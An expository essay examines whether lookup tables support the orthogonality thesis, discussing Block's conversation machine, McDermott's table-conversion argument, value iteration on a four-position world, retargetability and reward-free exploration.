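# Borrowed Intelligence: Whether an Optimal Lookup Table's Competence Belongs to Its Builder

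## The orthogonality thesis, optimal lookup tables and the question of their builder

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on its ultimate goals. A brilliant agent could devote itself to curing disease or to counting grains of sand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It matters to people who worry about powerful machines because it implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine want good things.

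A quick argument for the orthogonality thesis starts from a lookup table, a stored list that gives one action for each situation. For any goal, some list of actions serves it best, and a machine that follows that list will do as well as any genius could. So the highest competence seems compatible with any goal. This is an existence argument, which tries to show that something is possible by describing an example. But someone or something had to fill in the list. If the intelligence belongs to whatever filled it in, the example may not support the thesis.

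### Tables, policies and goals

A printed multiplication chart is a lookup table. Someone who wants seven times eight finds the row and column and reads 56 without multiplying. Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives a programming example. A program that needs products of numbers from 1 to 100 can run a multiplication algorithm on every request, or it can compute all 10,000 products beforehand and store them. Both methods give the same answers, but the second moves the work of multiplying to an earlier time.

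Harwood, in *Ruling out lookup tables*, distinguishes storing from calculating by structure. A lookup table has an identifiable row that holds a particular input and its output, while a program that calculates directly has no such rows. An observer cannot tell which of the two a system is from its answers to a finite number of questions, because a table can copy any finite stretch of behaviour.

A policy is any rule that assigns actions to situations. "Turn towards the church tower at every junction" is a policy for walking home through an unfamiliar town. A friend's card listing every junction and the turn to take there is also a policy, stored as a lookup table. A policy can also involve a lot of thinking along the way, as when the walker consults a map at each corner.

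A reward function expresses a goal as a number for each state of the world. We can compare policies by adding up these numbers over time. For the walker, each minute on the street might count −1 and each minute at home 0, so a longer walk gives a worse total. A policy is optimal for a given goal in a given world if no other policy does better. The friend's card is optimal if, from every starting junction, no other rule gets the walker home sooner. If each minute on the street counted +1 instead, an optimal card would keep the walker out all night.

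A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If someone saves money for a boat and wants the boat only for the pleasure of sailing, that pleasure is the final goal. A reward function describes a goal but doesn't determine whose goal it is. The card serves the walker's wish to get home, for example, but few people would say the card has that wish.

### What the thesis asserts

Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, there would be a possible agent at nearly every point. He adds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, be combined with "more or less any final goal". The "more or less" allows for some weak constraints. For example, a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated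 goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower one: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He needs to argue only for highly intelligent agents because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. He excludes goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that takes the agent twenty years to consult. He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Armstrong drops the suggestion that an agent could move freely from one goal to another, and discusses only which combinations of intelligence and goals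 are possible.

As Armstrong points out, "can exist" could still mean either that an agent is possible in theory or that people could actually build it. He offers direct evidence for the theoretical reading and says that his arguments make the practical one more likely without proving it. Neither reading is a forecast, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers move from "possible" to "likely" anyway. In an informal poll by its author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, though in a reworded poll 10 of 13 chose answers about mere possibility. The samples are tiny, but the warning is fair and applies to tables too, since an optimal table for a bizarre goal is no evidence about which goals real machines will have.

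The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong form, which differ over how hard it is to create an agent with a given goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. Under the weak form, because the goal is manageable, some possible agent design pursues it. Under the strong form, creating such an agent is no harder than pursuing the goal, and the agent needs no twisted reasoning or blind spot about how pointless paperclips are. Both forms require only one suitable design for each goal, so they allow that some designs can't hold some goals.

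### The table argument

Lookup tables look like a cheap way to supply the designs. The argument runs:

1. Take any goal that a reward function can express, in a world with finitely many situations and actions.
2. Some policy is optimal for that goal, and a lookup table can store it.
3. A machine that follows the table does as well at the goal as any agent could, however intelligent.
4. The goal was arbitrary, so the highest level of competence can go with any goal of this sort.

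The second step is standard mathematics, provided the reward totals stay finite (for instance because later rewards count for less). A town with ten junctions and three possible turns at each allows 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 different cards. Any two cards, such as one that is best from the station and one that is best from the market, can be merged into a third that copies, at each junction, the turn from whichever card does better from there. The merged card does at least as well as both from every starting point. Since the number of cards is finite, repeated merging ends in a card that no other card beats from any starting point. This proves that such a card exists without anyone having to draw one up.

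For some goals, the third step is weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky mentions the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Every policy fails at this equally, so every policy is optimal, including sitting still. Doing "as well as any agent could" suggests high competence only where some policies do better than others and doing better is hard.

### The objection

The objection grants that the table exists and asks where its entries came from. Yudkowsky presses the same point about consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT*: faced with a table that talks just like a person, he asks how anyone came by it. Applied to intelligence, the objection goes:

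1. The entries of an optimal table are right because of what would follow from each action, and something had to work that out.
2. Reading off an entry takes no intelligence, so the intelligence behind the table's success is the builder's.
3. A table for one strange goal is therefore evidence that some builder could serve that goal. To cover every goal, the argument needs builders that can serve every goal.
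4. Whether intelligence can serve any goal was the point at issue, so the argument assumes what it set out to prove.

"Builder" here means whatever person or process determined the entries, which need not be the person who wrote the program. If a programmer wrote a three-line loop to generate the 10,000 stored products, the loop is the builder. The objection is that the table's competence is borrowed. A system has borrowed competence when calculation done elsewhere, before it acted, explains its success at a task. The walker who gets through a strange town without a wrong turn has borrowed competence from the friend, who knows the town, and a bystander would be wrong to conclude that the walker knows it too.

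Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), takes this view of programs in general. When an engineer studies one IQ test task, finds a solution and writes it as a program, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He considers the finished program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry the proof of a theorem.

### Why the definition of intelligence matters

Chollet can say this because he defines intelligence as the process of acquiring new skills. A defender of the table argument does not have to accept that definition. Armstrong in effect rejects it, since he cares whether an agent achieves its goals in general situations and sets aside whether its inner process fits some account of intelligence. If success is the test, the table is intelligent because it succeeds, whatever its history, and the second step of the objection fails.

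In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) measure intelligence by performance across a wide range of environments, and they accept that a lookup table could therefore qualify. The philosopher Ned Block had judged a conversation machine with stored replies to be unintelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of precomputed answers.

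Even so, a success-based definition is harder for a table to meet than it first appears. Legg and Hutter require success in many environments, each with its own rewards, so a card for one town and one destination would score poorly. A high-scoring table would need good entries for a great many worlds and goals, and would therefore have the range that the objection demands of the builder. Armstrong at one point describes intelligence as solving problems with limited knowledge and resources, and a gigantic table does poorly by that standard because of the resources it needs. Legg and Hutter, however, reject any such limit as superfluous or wrong.

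Other definitions exclude the table without referring to its builder. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) scores a system by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can give by the length of its full description. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so it scores log<sub>2</sub> 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01, and the score falls towards zero as the table grows. A multiplication algorithm stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its score rises. The table fails because it stores each answer separately, whereas Choi would call the algorithm intelligent even though somebody wrote it.

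Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a lookup table does none of these while it runs. So the table argument may apply to Armstrong's version of the thesis but not to Bostrom's. This part of the dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence", and people can define the word however they like. The third step of the objection remains whichever definition they choose, because what builders can do is still an open question.

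### Three claims to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from running together three different claims:

- **(a)** Best actions exist for every goal.
- **(b)** Something can compute them for every goal.
- **(c)** An intelligent agent can have any of these goals as its own final goal.

The merging of cards proves (a) for finite worlds, but (b) does not follow from (a). Yudkowsky describes the goal of making the SHA512 hash of a description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that scrambles any data into a string of fixed length, called a hash. A best table for this goal exists in a finite model of the universe, but nobody would have any idea how to find its entries, however much the aliens paid. Claim (b) must therefore either be restricted to manageable goals or assume a builder with unlimited resources.

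Bostrom asserts something close to (b) when he writes that intelligent search for the best plans and policies can serve any goal. A builder capable of such search is goal-general, meaning that it can work out good actions for many different goals when only the goal it is given changes. Not every capable builder is goal-general, as an example from Chollet shows. People can find close to the shortest round trip through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. An excellent table of short routes would therefore be poor evidence that its human builder could have served the opposite goal.

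*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) generalises the worry. It argues that evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning around what organisms need, so evolved intelligence comes with values, and an absolute separation of the two is unrealistic. This is a serious point about evolved builders, but it does not refute (b), which requires only that something can do the computing. People who are bad at long routes can still write a program that is good at them.

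The step from (b) to (c) goes from an agent paid to make paperclips to one that wants paperclips for their own sake. A person paid by the aliens computes excellent paperclip plans for the money. Yudkowsky holds that an agent could run the same calculation unpaid, but allows that the strong form would be false if wanting paperclips required a defect that made the agent less intelligent. A builder that computes for any customer does not settle whether the strong form is true, because the builder's own final goal may be the fee.

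Whether a table could itself be the agent in (c) depends on what it takes to have a goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) permits attributing a matching goal, and matching beliefs about its surroundings, to any policy that is optimal for a problem. By these standards the friend's card has the goal of getting home, since it leads there from every junction in town. Bostrom is more demanding and suggests that an agent may "have" a goal only if the goal is functionally integrated with its decision-making. The card lists turns but doesn't mention home, so by Bostrom's standard the goal, like the calculation, is probably the friend's and not the card's.

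## Block's conversation machine, whose replies were all written beforehand

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes the best-known lookup table in philosophy, a machine that carries on one side of a conversation. Block devised it as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block refined the definition to say that a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His machine meets this definition, but he argued that it has no intelligence. By "intelligence" he means thought or reason, which a dull person has as well as a brilliant one.

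### How the machine works

People can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has only so many keys, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps only the "sensible" ones, in which the second party's replies make sense, whatever rubbish the first party types. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imitate a particular person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a keyboard to answer silly questions.

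A very simple machine then uses the list:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

The machine always finds a match because the team kept every sensible conversation. In a variant, the programmers write exactly one reply to each possible opening, then one to each possible follow-up, and so on, so the conversations form a tree. This variant is a lookup table in which the situation is the whole conversation so far and the action is the next sentence. Block gives sample entries in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, the aunt says to ask her nephew,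 who is the professor. If the judge then types a row of alternating x's and y's, she answers that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

Nobody could build the machine, since it would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block needs it only to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence fails if something unintelligent could conceivably satisfy it. He also extends the example to a robot that acts. If the robot's senses can register only finitely many patterns in a given time, programmers could list those patterns and store a suitable movement for each. The robot would then behave like a person in every situation by following a list, just as the walker follows the friend's card.

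Block thinks the machine is no cleverer than a toaster. As he puts it, "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." A person can borrow competence in the same way. Someone who understands only English could memorise replies in Chinese and appear to hold a brilliant conversation.

### When a machine's intelligence is its own

The first objection Block considers is that people program every computer, so if the programmers get the credit for Aunt Bertha's replies, they also deserve the credit for anything any machine does, and no machine could ever be intelligent. Block answers that his argument doesn't rely on the principle that programmers deserve the credit for whatever their machines do. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he expects them to do it by giving the machine means of learning and solving problems. Its intelligence will then be its own, just as a child's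 intelligence is the child's even if the parents worked hard to produce it.

The conversation machine is different because somebody thought of each reply. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer, say Jones, wrote that pun as an answer to that particular remark, and the other programmers can say that Jones thought of it and is clever. Block's argument suggests a way to tell whose cleverness a response shows. It is a person's if that person had already thought of the response for that occasion, and the machine's if the machine worked it out by general means.

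McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives an example that fits the second half of the test. A program can play a game much better than the person who wrote it. It can find a forced win many moves deep that the programmer never thought of and could not have seen that far ahead.

The programmers of the conversation machine do not have to foresee what a judge might say, because they go through every sequence of letters a judge could type, as Block explained in a web forum post under the name NedBlock (2010). One of those sequences describes a laser and another describes a similar device that breaks the laws of physics, and the programmers come to each in turn. Listing the questions therefore takes no insight, and only writing the replies takes intelligence. The same is true of any lookup table. For example, a clerk could list the junctions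 in a town without knowing which way to turn at any of them.

### Live relays and stored replies

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio. When an intelligent person is at the other end, the radio gives out sensible replies, but nobody credits the radio with them. That person has to hear the questions, whereas the machine's programmers never receive anything the judge types and could all have died years before. Block therefore says that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly and the radio does not. He needs this difference because the definition he is attacking concerns capacities, so a radio would not be a counterexample to it.

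His other comparison is a chess trick. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. He looks like a genius until people learn his method, which he found in a comic book. The intelligence behind his moves belongs to the other players. Unlike the table, Jones needs those players to be present, because if one leaves he has no next move to copy. He also can't do better than one win and one loss, or two draws, because both boards carry the same game. A stored table could hold good replies to every opponent.

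McDermott doubts that storing the replies beforehand makes as much difference as Block thinks. Suppose an actor answers the judge live in the character of Aunt Bertha. Anyone who entered this arrangement in a Turing test as a machine would be cheating. Now suppose many actors each record a reply to one possible next remark before the judge types anything. The judge hears whichever recording fits, and is still talking to the actors. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually the whole hour. McDermott finds no point at which they stop being the ones who answer. He regards a table that people wrote as a transmission line with a long delay, and would disqualify it from the test. He and Block disagree about whether the table has a capacity of its own, but both credit the replies to the people who thought of them.

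### Whether the inner workings matter

Block concludes more generally that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its inner processes are the reason. Interviewed by Marshall in *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, he said that we know the machine is unintelligent because it can only reproduce answers that people gave it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, it would have answered stupidly. He considers this a fact about what the machine can say, and thinks the judge is fooled only because they don't know it. He therefore thinks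 the example supports a form of behaviourism, the family of views on which outward behaviour determines whether someone thinks.

Ben-Yami's imagined swap of answers can also be applied to the walker's card. If somebody changed every turn on the card to the worst one, the walker could follow it just as faithfully and would get lost. The entries must have made the original card good, since the walker reads both cards the same way. But it is hard to see this as a fact about behaviour. By stipulation, the machine has a sensible reply to everything the judge could type in the hour, so no further question would expose it. The judge would need to know the machine's history or construction to learn that people supplied the answers, or that it would have given other answers just as readily. Ben-Yami's argument therefore seems to help the objection about builders more than it helps behaviourism.

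In a footnote, Block says the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because of its history. It would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Block therefore uses the simplicity of the lookup to show that the table has no intelligence, and its history to show whose intelligence appears in the replies. He thinks real intelligence needs some "richness" of processing and regrets that he can't say much more about what that is. But his argument needs only one clear case without it, just as we could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better one.

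The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed repairing the definition instead, so that a system would count as intelligent if it replied sensibly and avoided a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that this change concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the system's inner process. The same could be said of Choi's measure, which depends on the length of a system's full description. A table with one reply for each possible 100-word conversation scores about 10<sup>−400</sup> on that measure.

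### A table made from a thinking program

McDermott's main argument concerns a table that no person wrote. Suppose scientists develop a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it is conscious. It has beliefs, such as that her husband's name is Herb. It reads a remark, reacts in the light of its beliefs, updates them and waits for the next remark. McDermott shows how a purely automatic process could turn this program into a table:

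1. Replace the instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every remark the judge could type.
2. In each branch the remark is now fixed, so work out the reply and the updated beliefs, and write them in.
3. Repeat this for the next remark within each branch, until every branch has used up the hour.

At the start, the program stores the husband's name once. By the end, "Herb" appears as a reply in a vast number of separate branches, and the store of beliefs is gone because the program no longer uses it. What remains works just like Block's table. Optimising compilers, which rewrite software to make it run faster, make similar changes on a small scale. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer. He concludes that if the program had mental states, the table has them too. So nobody can dismiss a table as unintelligent just because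 it is a table, although this doesn't mean that every table thinks.

The problem is the second step. To work out what the program would reply to a remark, something has to run the program on it or do equivalent work. By the time the table is finished, the program has in effect held every conversation in it, much as the actors did. McDermott calls the rewriting mindless, and its rules may well be, but if the actors' table records the actors' thoughts, this one seems to record the program's. He could reply that the actors are conscious and the program may not be, but he objected to the actors' table because it transmits their mental states, and he is willing to grant mental states to the program.

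His argument also proceeds by small steps, which is risky with a vague word like "intelligent". If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, but if you keep taking grains, you will eventually no longer have a heap. Ben-Yami discusses this puzzle in the interview with Marshall and holds that, for vague concepts, what is true of each step need not be true of many steps together. If he is right, a program could lose its intelligence on the way to becoming a table even though no one step removed it.

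### Entries that nobody thought of

An optimal table may contain good actions that never occurred to anyone. Suppose the walker's card comes from a route-finding program rather than a friend. The programmer wrote a general method for finding the quickest way home and has never seen the town. At the bridge, the card lists a turn that no person thought of. It leads away from home and looks like a mistake, but it saves ten minutes.

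By Block's test, the programmer deserves credit for the method but not for that turn, just as parents don't get credit for their child's joke. The credit doesn't belong to the card either, because reading off a turn is as elementary as finding a matching conversation. That leaves the procedure that worked out the turn, and Block's remarks about machines with general means of solving problems suggest that any intelligence in the choice belongs to that procedure.

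There may be no such intelligence, however. The program might have found the turn by timing every possible route, and Block never says how rich a process must be to count as intelligent. He is wary even of a robot whose computer deduces what you would say from a description of your psychology. He doubts that deducing the results of your thinking is itself thinking, though he admits that his argument is only a sketch. So every entry in a table could be right even if no intelligence, in Block's sense, went into choosing it. The objection to the table argument attributed the intelligence behind a table's success to the builder. It would be safer to attribute only the work to the builder, since whether it took intelligence depends on how the builder did it.

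Block allows that the programmers might use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to choose her replies, and says that his essential point would stand. He is right that the table would be no cleverer. But if the programmers applied the theory mechanically and this produced a pun, nobody would have thought of the pun, and it would no longer be accurate to call the intelligence theirs. *Representation in large language models* discusses a present-day case that falls in between.

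The paper (2025) considers the suggestion that language models memorise patterns from their training text and repeat them, which would make the models learned lookup tables. If so, people would have written the stored material, but nobody would have chosen it as the answer to a particular question.

Block argues only about intelligence, not goals. The programmers want a convincing conversation, and Aunt Bertha, as they write her, may want to go home, but his argument doesn't settle whether the machine could want either. His example does show that the same builder could serve opposite aims, at least for this task. The programmers must be able to tell sense from nonsense to pick out the sensible conversations, and they could use the same skill to build a machine that talks nonsense. Their own final goal might be to earn their wages in both cases.

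## A four-position world solved for opposite goals by one procedure

Block's imaginary programmers could have built a machine that talks nonsense, but nobody can check how they would have done it, because the example relies on their judgement. In a small enough world, the builder's whole calculation fits on a page. The world used here has four positions in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and a machine that can move Left or Right. Moving Left from position 1 or Right from position 4 hits a wall and leaves the machine where it is.

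Goal A gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends on position 4, and Goal B gives the same reward for each step that ends on position 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when delayed one step and 0.81 when delayed two. A table for this world lists one move for each position, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible tables. A builder could score all 16, but a standard procedure finds the best one without doing so.

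### Value iteration

The procedure is value iteration, which Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, credit to Bellman. It works out the best total reward available from each position with one step to go, then with two steps to go, and so on:

V<sub>n+1</sub>(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [ r(s′) + γ V<sub>n</sub>(s′) ]

- s is a position and a is a move, Left or Right.
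- s′ is the position where move a leads from s.
- r(s′) is the reward for a step that ends on s′.
- γ is the discount, here 0.9.
- V<sub>n</sub>(s) is the best total that n steps can earn from s. V<sub>0</sub> is 0 everywhere.
- max<sub>a</sub> means "take the larger of the results for Left and Right".

A sweep applies the formula once to all four positions. For goal A, the first sweep counts only immediate rewards. Right earns 1 from positions 3 and 4, and no move from position 1 or 2 earns anything, so the values are (0, 0, 1, 1). In the second sweep, Right from position 2 leads to position 3, whose value of 1 counts as 0.9. Right from position 3 earns 1 at once and 0.9 afterwards. The values become (0, 0.9, 1.9, 1.9). The third sweep gives (0.81, 1.71, 2.71, 2.71), and position 1 has a positive value for the first time.

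With further sweeps, the values converge to (8.1, 9, 10, 10). The 10 for position 4 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which a machine earns by pushing against the right-hand wall forever. The builder then uses these values to compare the two moves at each position and fill in the table. At position 2, Right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while Left is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Right is also better at the other positions, so the best table for goal A is "Right everywhere".

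To serve goal B, the builder changes one line of the input, the list of rewards for each position, from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 0). The same formula then gives "Left everywhere".

The row is symmetric and goal B is the mirror image of goal A, so this example may be too easy. Suppose instead that only position 2 gives a reward. There is no wall beside position 2, so the machine can't stay there. The best it can do is step off and come back, receiving a reward of 1 on every second step.

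| Values after | Position 4 pays (goal A) | Position 1 pays (goal B) | Position 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sweep | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 sweeps | 0, 0.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.9, 1.9, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 |
| 3 sweeps | 0.81, 1.71, 2.71, 2.71 | 2.71, 2.71, 1.71, 0.81 | 1.81, 0.9, 1.81, 0.9 |
| Final | 8.1, 9, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 9, 8.1 | 5.26, 4.74, 5.26, 4.74 |

When position 2 gives the reward, the best table has Right at position 1 and Left at positions 3 and 4. At position 2 itself, both moves are worth 4.74 because the return is equally quick from either side, so two tables are equally good. Littman and colleagues point out that a problem can have more than one best policy, even though its best totals are unique.

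### What a change of goal costs the builder

A sweep covers eight combinations of position and move. Each combination takes one multiplication and one addition, and each of the four positions then takes one comparison, for a total of 20 operations. The reward is one of the numbers added, so a sweep takes 20 operations whatever the goal.

In worlds with chance, a move may lead to any of several states, so the formula weights each possible result by its probability and adds them up. Littman and colleagues estimate that a sweep takes roughly M × N<sup>2</sup> operations for N states and M moves, an expression that doesn't include the reward either.

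The number of sweeps, however, can depend on the exact rewards. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) describes a world with three states in which the machine chooses between a single reward now and a reward of 1 on every later step. With a discount of 0.9, the later rewards are worth 9 in total. If the immediate reward is 8, value iteration first picks the better option on sweep 22. If it is 8.999, that happens on sweep 88, and the number grows without limit as the immediate reward gets closer to 9.

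A builder who will accept a nearly optimal table avoids this problem. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) proves a limit on the number of sweeps that depends only on the discount, the accuracy required and the spread of the rewards. For all three goals in the row, 44 sweeps are enough to produce a table within 0.1 of the best total. The paper's stopping rule ends the calculation when a sweep raises every value by almost the same amount. For goals A and B, this happens on the third sweep, when all four values rise by 0.81. When the reward is at position 2, the values rise on alternate sweeps and the rule needs all 44.

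What researchers knew about computing exactly optimal tables changed in November 2026. When Littman and colleagues first presented their paper in 1995, there was no known general method whose number of arithmetic steps depended only on the numbers of states and moves. Finding an optimal table can always be written as a linear program, the problem of finding the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. But the classic guarantee for linear programs allowed more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

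OpenAI has now released an algorithm without this dependence, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Littman and colleagues had already noted that such an algorithm would also work for decision problems. A builder can therefore find an exactly optimal table in a number of steps that does not depend on the rewards it is given.

Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, had earlier proved such a guarantee for worlds without chance, like the row. The procedure starts with any table and repeatedly changes the single entry that offers the largest gain. Howard's policy iteration, a popular relative, in each round changes every entry that can be improved. Given goal A and the table for goal B, it changes positions 3 and 4 to Right in the first round, position 2 in the second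 and position 1 in the third.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed worlds in which the number of rounds the procedure needs grows exponentially with the number of positions. They chose the rewards so that the procedure goes through the tables like a binary counter. If every reward in those worlds were zero, it would stop at once. A builder can therefore accept any goal and still be impractically slow for some, even though another builder would handle the same goals easily.

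### The question about the builder gets an answer

The table argument covers every goal only if its builders can handle every goal. In the row, value iteration built the tables for goal A, the opposite goal B and a lopsided third goal without any change to the procedure. It is goal-general because the goal is one of its inputs. For finite worlds and goals someone can write down as a list of rewards, this establishes claim (b), that something can compute the best actions for every goal.

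As with the route-finding program that filled in the walker's card, the procedure determines the moves, not the programmer. It is less clear whether this takes intelligence. Value iteration looks ahead and compares the results of different actions, which is planning in Bostrom's sense, but it does so exhaustively in a world simple enough for a child to solve at a glance.

The machine need not borrow its competence, either. It could store the formula, a map of the row, and the reward line instead of the table, and run value iteration before every move. It would behave exactly like the machine with the table, but the calculation behind its moves would be its own. It would also come closer to Bostrom's standard for having a goal, because the reward line would be used in every decision. But someone else would still have written that line, so a critic could deny that the machine wants anything.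 Claim (c), about an agent's own final goals, therefore stays open.

### Rewriting a table and retargeting its builder

AI researchers call a system retargetable if it is easy to change which goal it pursues. This test is more useful if the change must be small compared with the whole system. Otherwise every lookup table would qualify trivially, since anyone can replace all its entries, and wholesale replacement would turn any system into any other.

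Switching from goal A to goal B in the four-position row changes two numbers in the builder's reward line and all four entries in the table. In a row of a million positions, the same switch would still change only two numbers in the reward line, but it would change a million entries in the table.

Counting entries makes the table seem a little harder to adapt than it is, though. The short instruction "Swap Left and Right throughout" turns the best table for A into the best table for B, however long the row is. Crossing the wires of the machine's controls would have the same effect. This works only because the two goals are mirror images. If the reward is at position 2, the swapped table, "Left everywhere", collects at most one reward before the machine gets stuck against the left-hand wall.

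The instruction "throw the table away and run value iteration again" is also short, and it works for every goal. Instruction length is therefore a poor measure by itself, because here the builder computes the whole new table and the old one contributes nothing. How much the person making the change has to know matters more. That person needs to know only the new goal to retarget the builder, but rewriting the table by hand would require knowing the right move in every position, which is what the builder computes.

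A larger table could include the goal among its situations. Twelve entries would cover all three goals in the row, and changing the goal input would switch between them. But the table would have no entries for a new goal, such as a reward at position 3, whereas value iteration would need only a new reward line.

Retargetability therefore differs from reliability. A table that is optimal from every position and a machine that recalculates each move behave the same way, so both succeed from any starting point. But how easily someone can retarget them depends on how they work inside. AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses all its actions by search, is the extreme case of a system that calculates everything. The table for goal A is close to the opposite extreme, since it stores all of the builder's results without the method that produced them.

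### Learning the world before knowing the goal

So far the builder has had a complete map of the row, which shows where every move leads. A sceptic could say that planning may work for any goal once the map exists, but that a builder's goal might affect what it learns in the first place.

The row shows how that could happen. Suppose a machine starts on position 3, has no information about the row except that no step can earn more than 1, and pursues only goal A. It tries Right twice and earns 1 each time, so it has no reason to try anything else. It never visits positions 1 and 2, so its map would be useless to anyone with goal B.

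But a machine that ignores rewards can learn the whole row quickly. Starting from position 1, it moves Left once, Right four times and Left three times. In those eight steps it tries both moves at every position, and it can use the resulting map for any goal. One trial of each is enough because a move from a given position always has the same result. When a move can have several outcomes, the machine must try it many times, and it isn't obvious how to explore well without knowing what the information is for.

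Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. In the exploration phase, a learner acts over a number of episodes, each H steps long, and sees where its moves lead but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task difficult, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from its records alone.

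Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each point in the episode, set up an artificial goal that pays only for being in that state at that time. Run an existing learning algorithm on each of these goals to get policies that reach the state as often as possible.
2. Follow policies drawn at random from this collection and record what happens.
3. Estimate the probability of each outcome of each move by counting.
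4. When a real reward function arrives, run a planner such as value iteration on the estimated probabilities.

Some states may be so hard to reach that the learner can't collect enough data about them. The method ignores any state that every policy has only a tiny chance of reaching, since such a state can add very little to the total reward under any goal.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner can produce policies within ε of the best total for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. For N states and M moves, the number of episodes it needs is at most

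c × [ H<sup>5</sup>N<sup>2</sup>M ι / ε<sup>2</sup> + H<sup>7</sup>N<sup>4</sup>M ι<sup>3</sup> / ε ]

where c is a fixed constant and ι is the logarithm of NMH/(pε). The proof shows that the estimated probabilities give nearly the right total for every policy under every reward function. A policy that looks best on the estimated map must then be nearly best in the real world.

This learner explores by making up its own goals. It tries to reach every reachable state in turn, so the real goal has no influence on what it learns. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes a simpler method that needs no made-up goals and directly reduces the error in the estimated total reward of every policy under every reward function.

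Goal-general knowledge takes more experience to acquire. Jin and colleagues prove that any method with their guarantee needs at least on the order of H<sup>2</sup>N<sup>2</sup>M/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes in the worst case, which is N times as many as learning for one reward function fixed in advance. For example, a machine might have two levers, each of which releases one of a hundred prizes at random. Someone who knows what every prize is worth needs to learn only the average payout of each lever, but someone who must be ready for any future price list has to learn how often each lever releases each prize.

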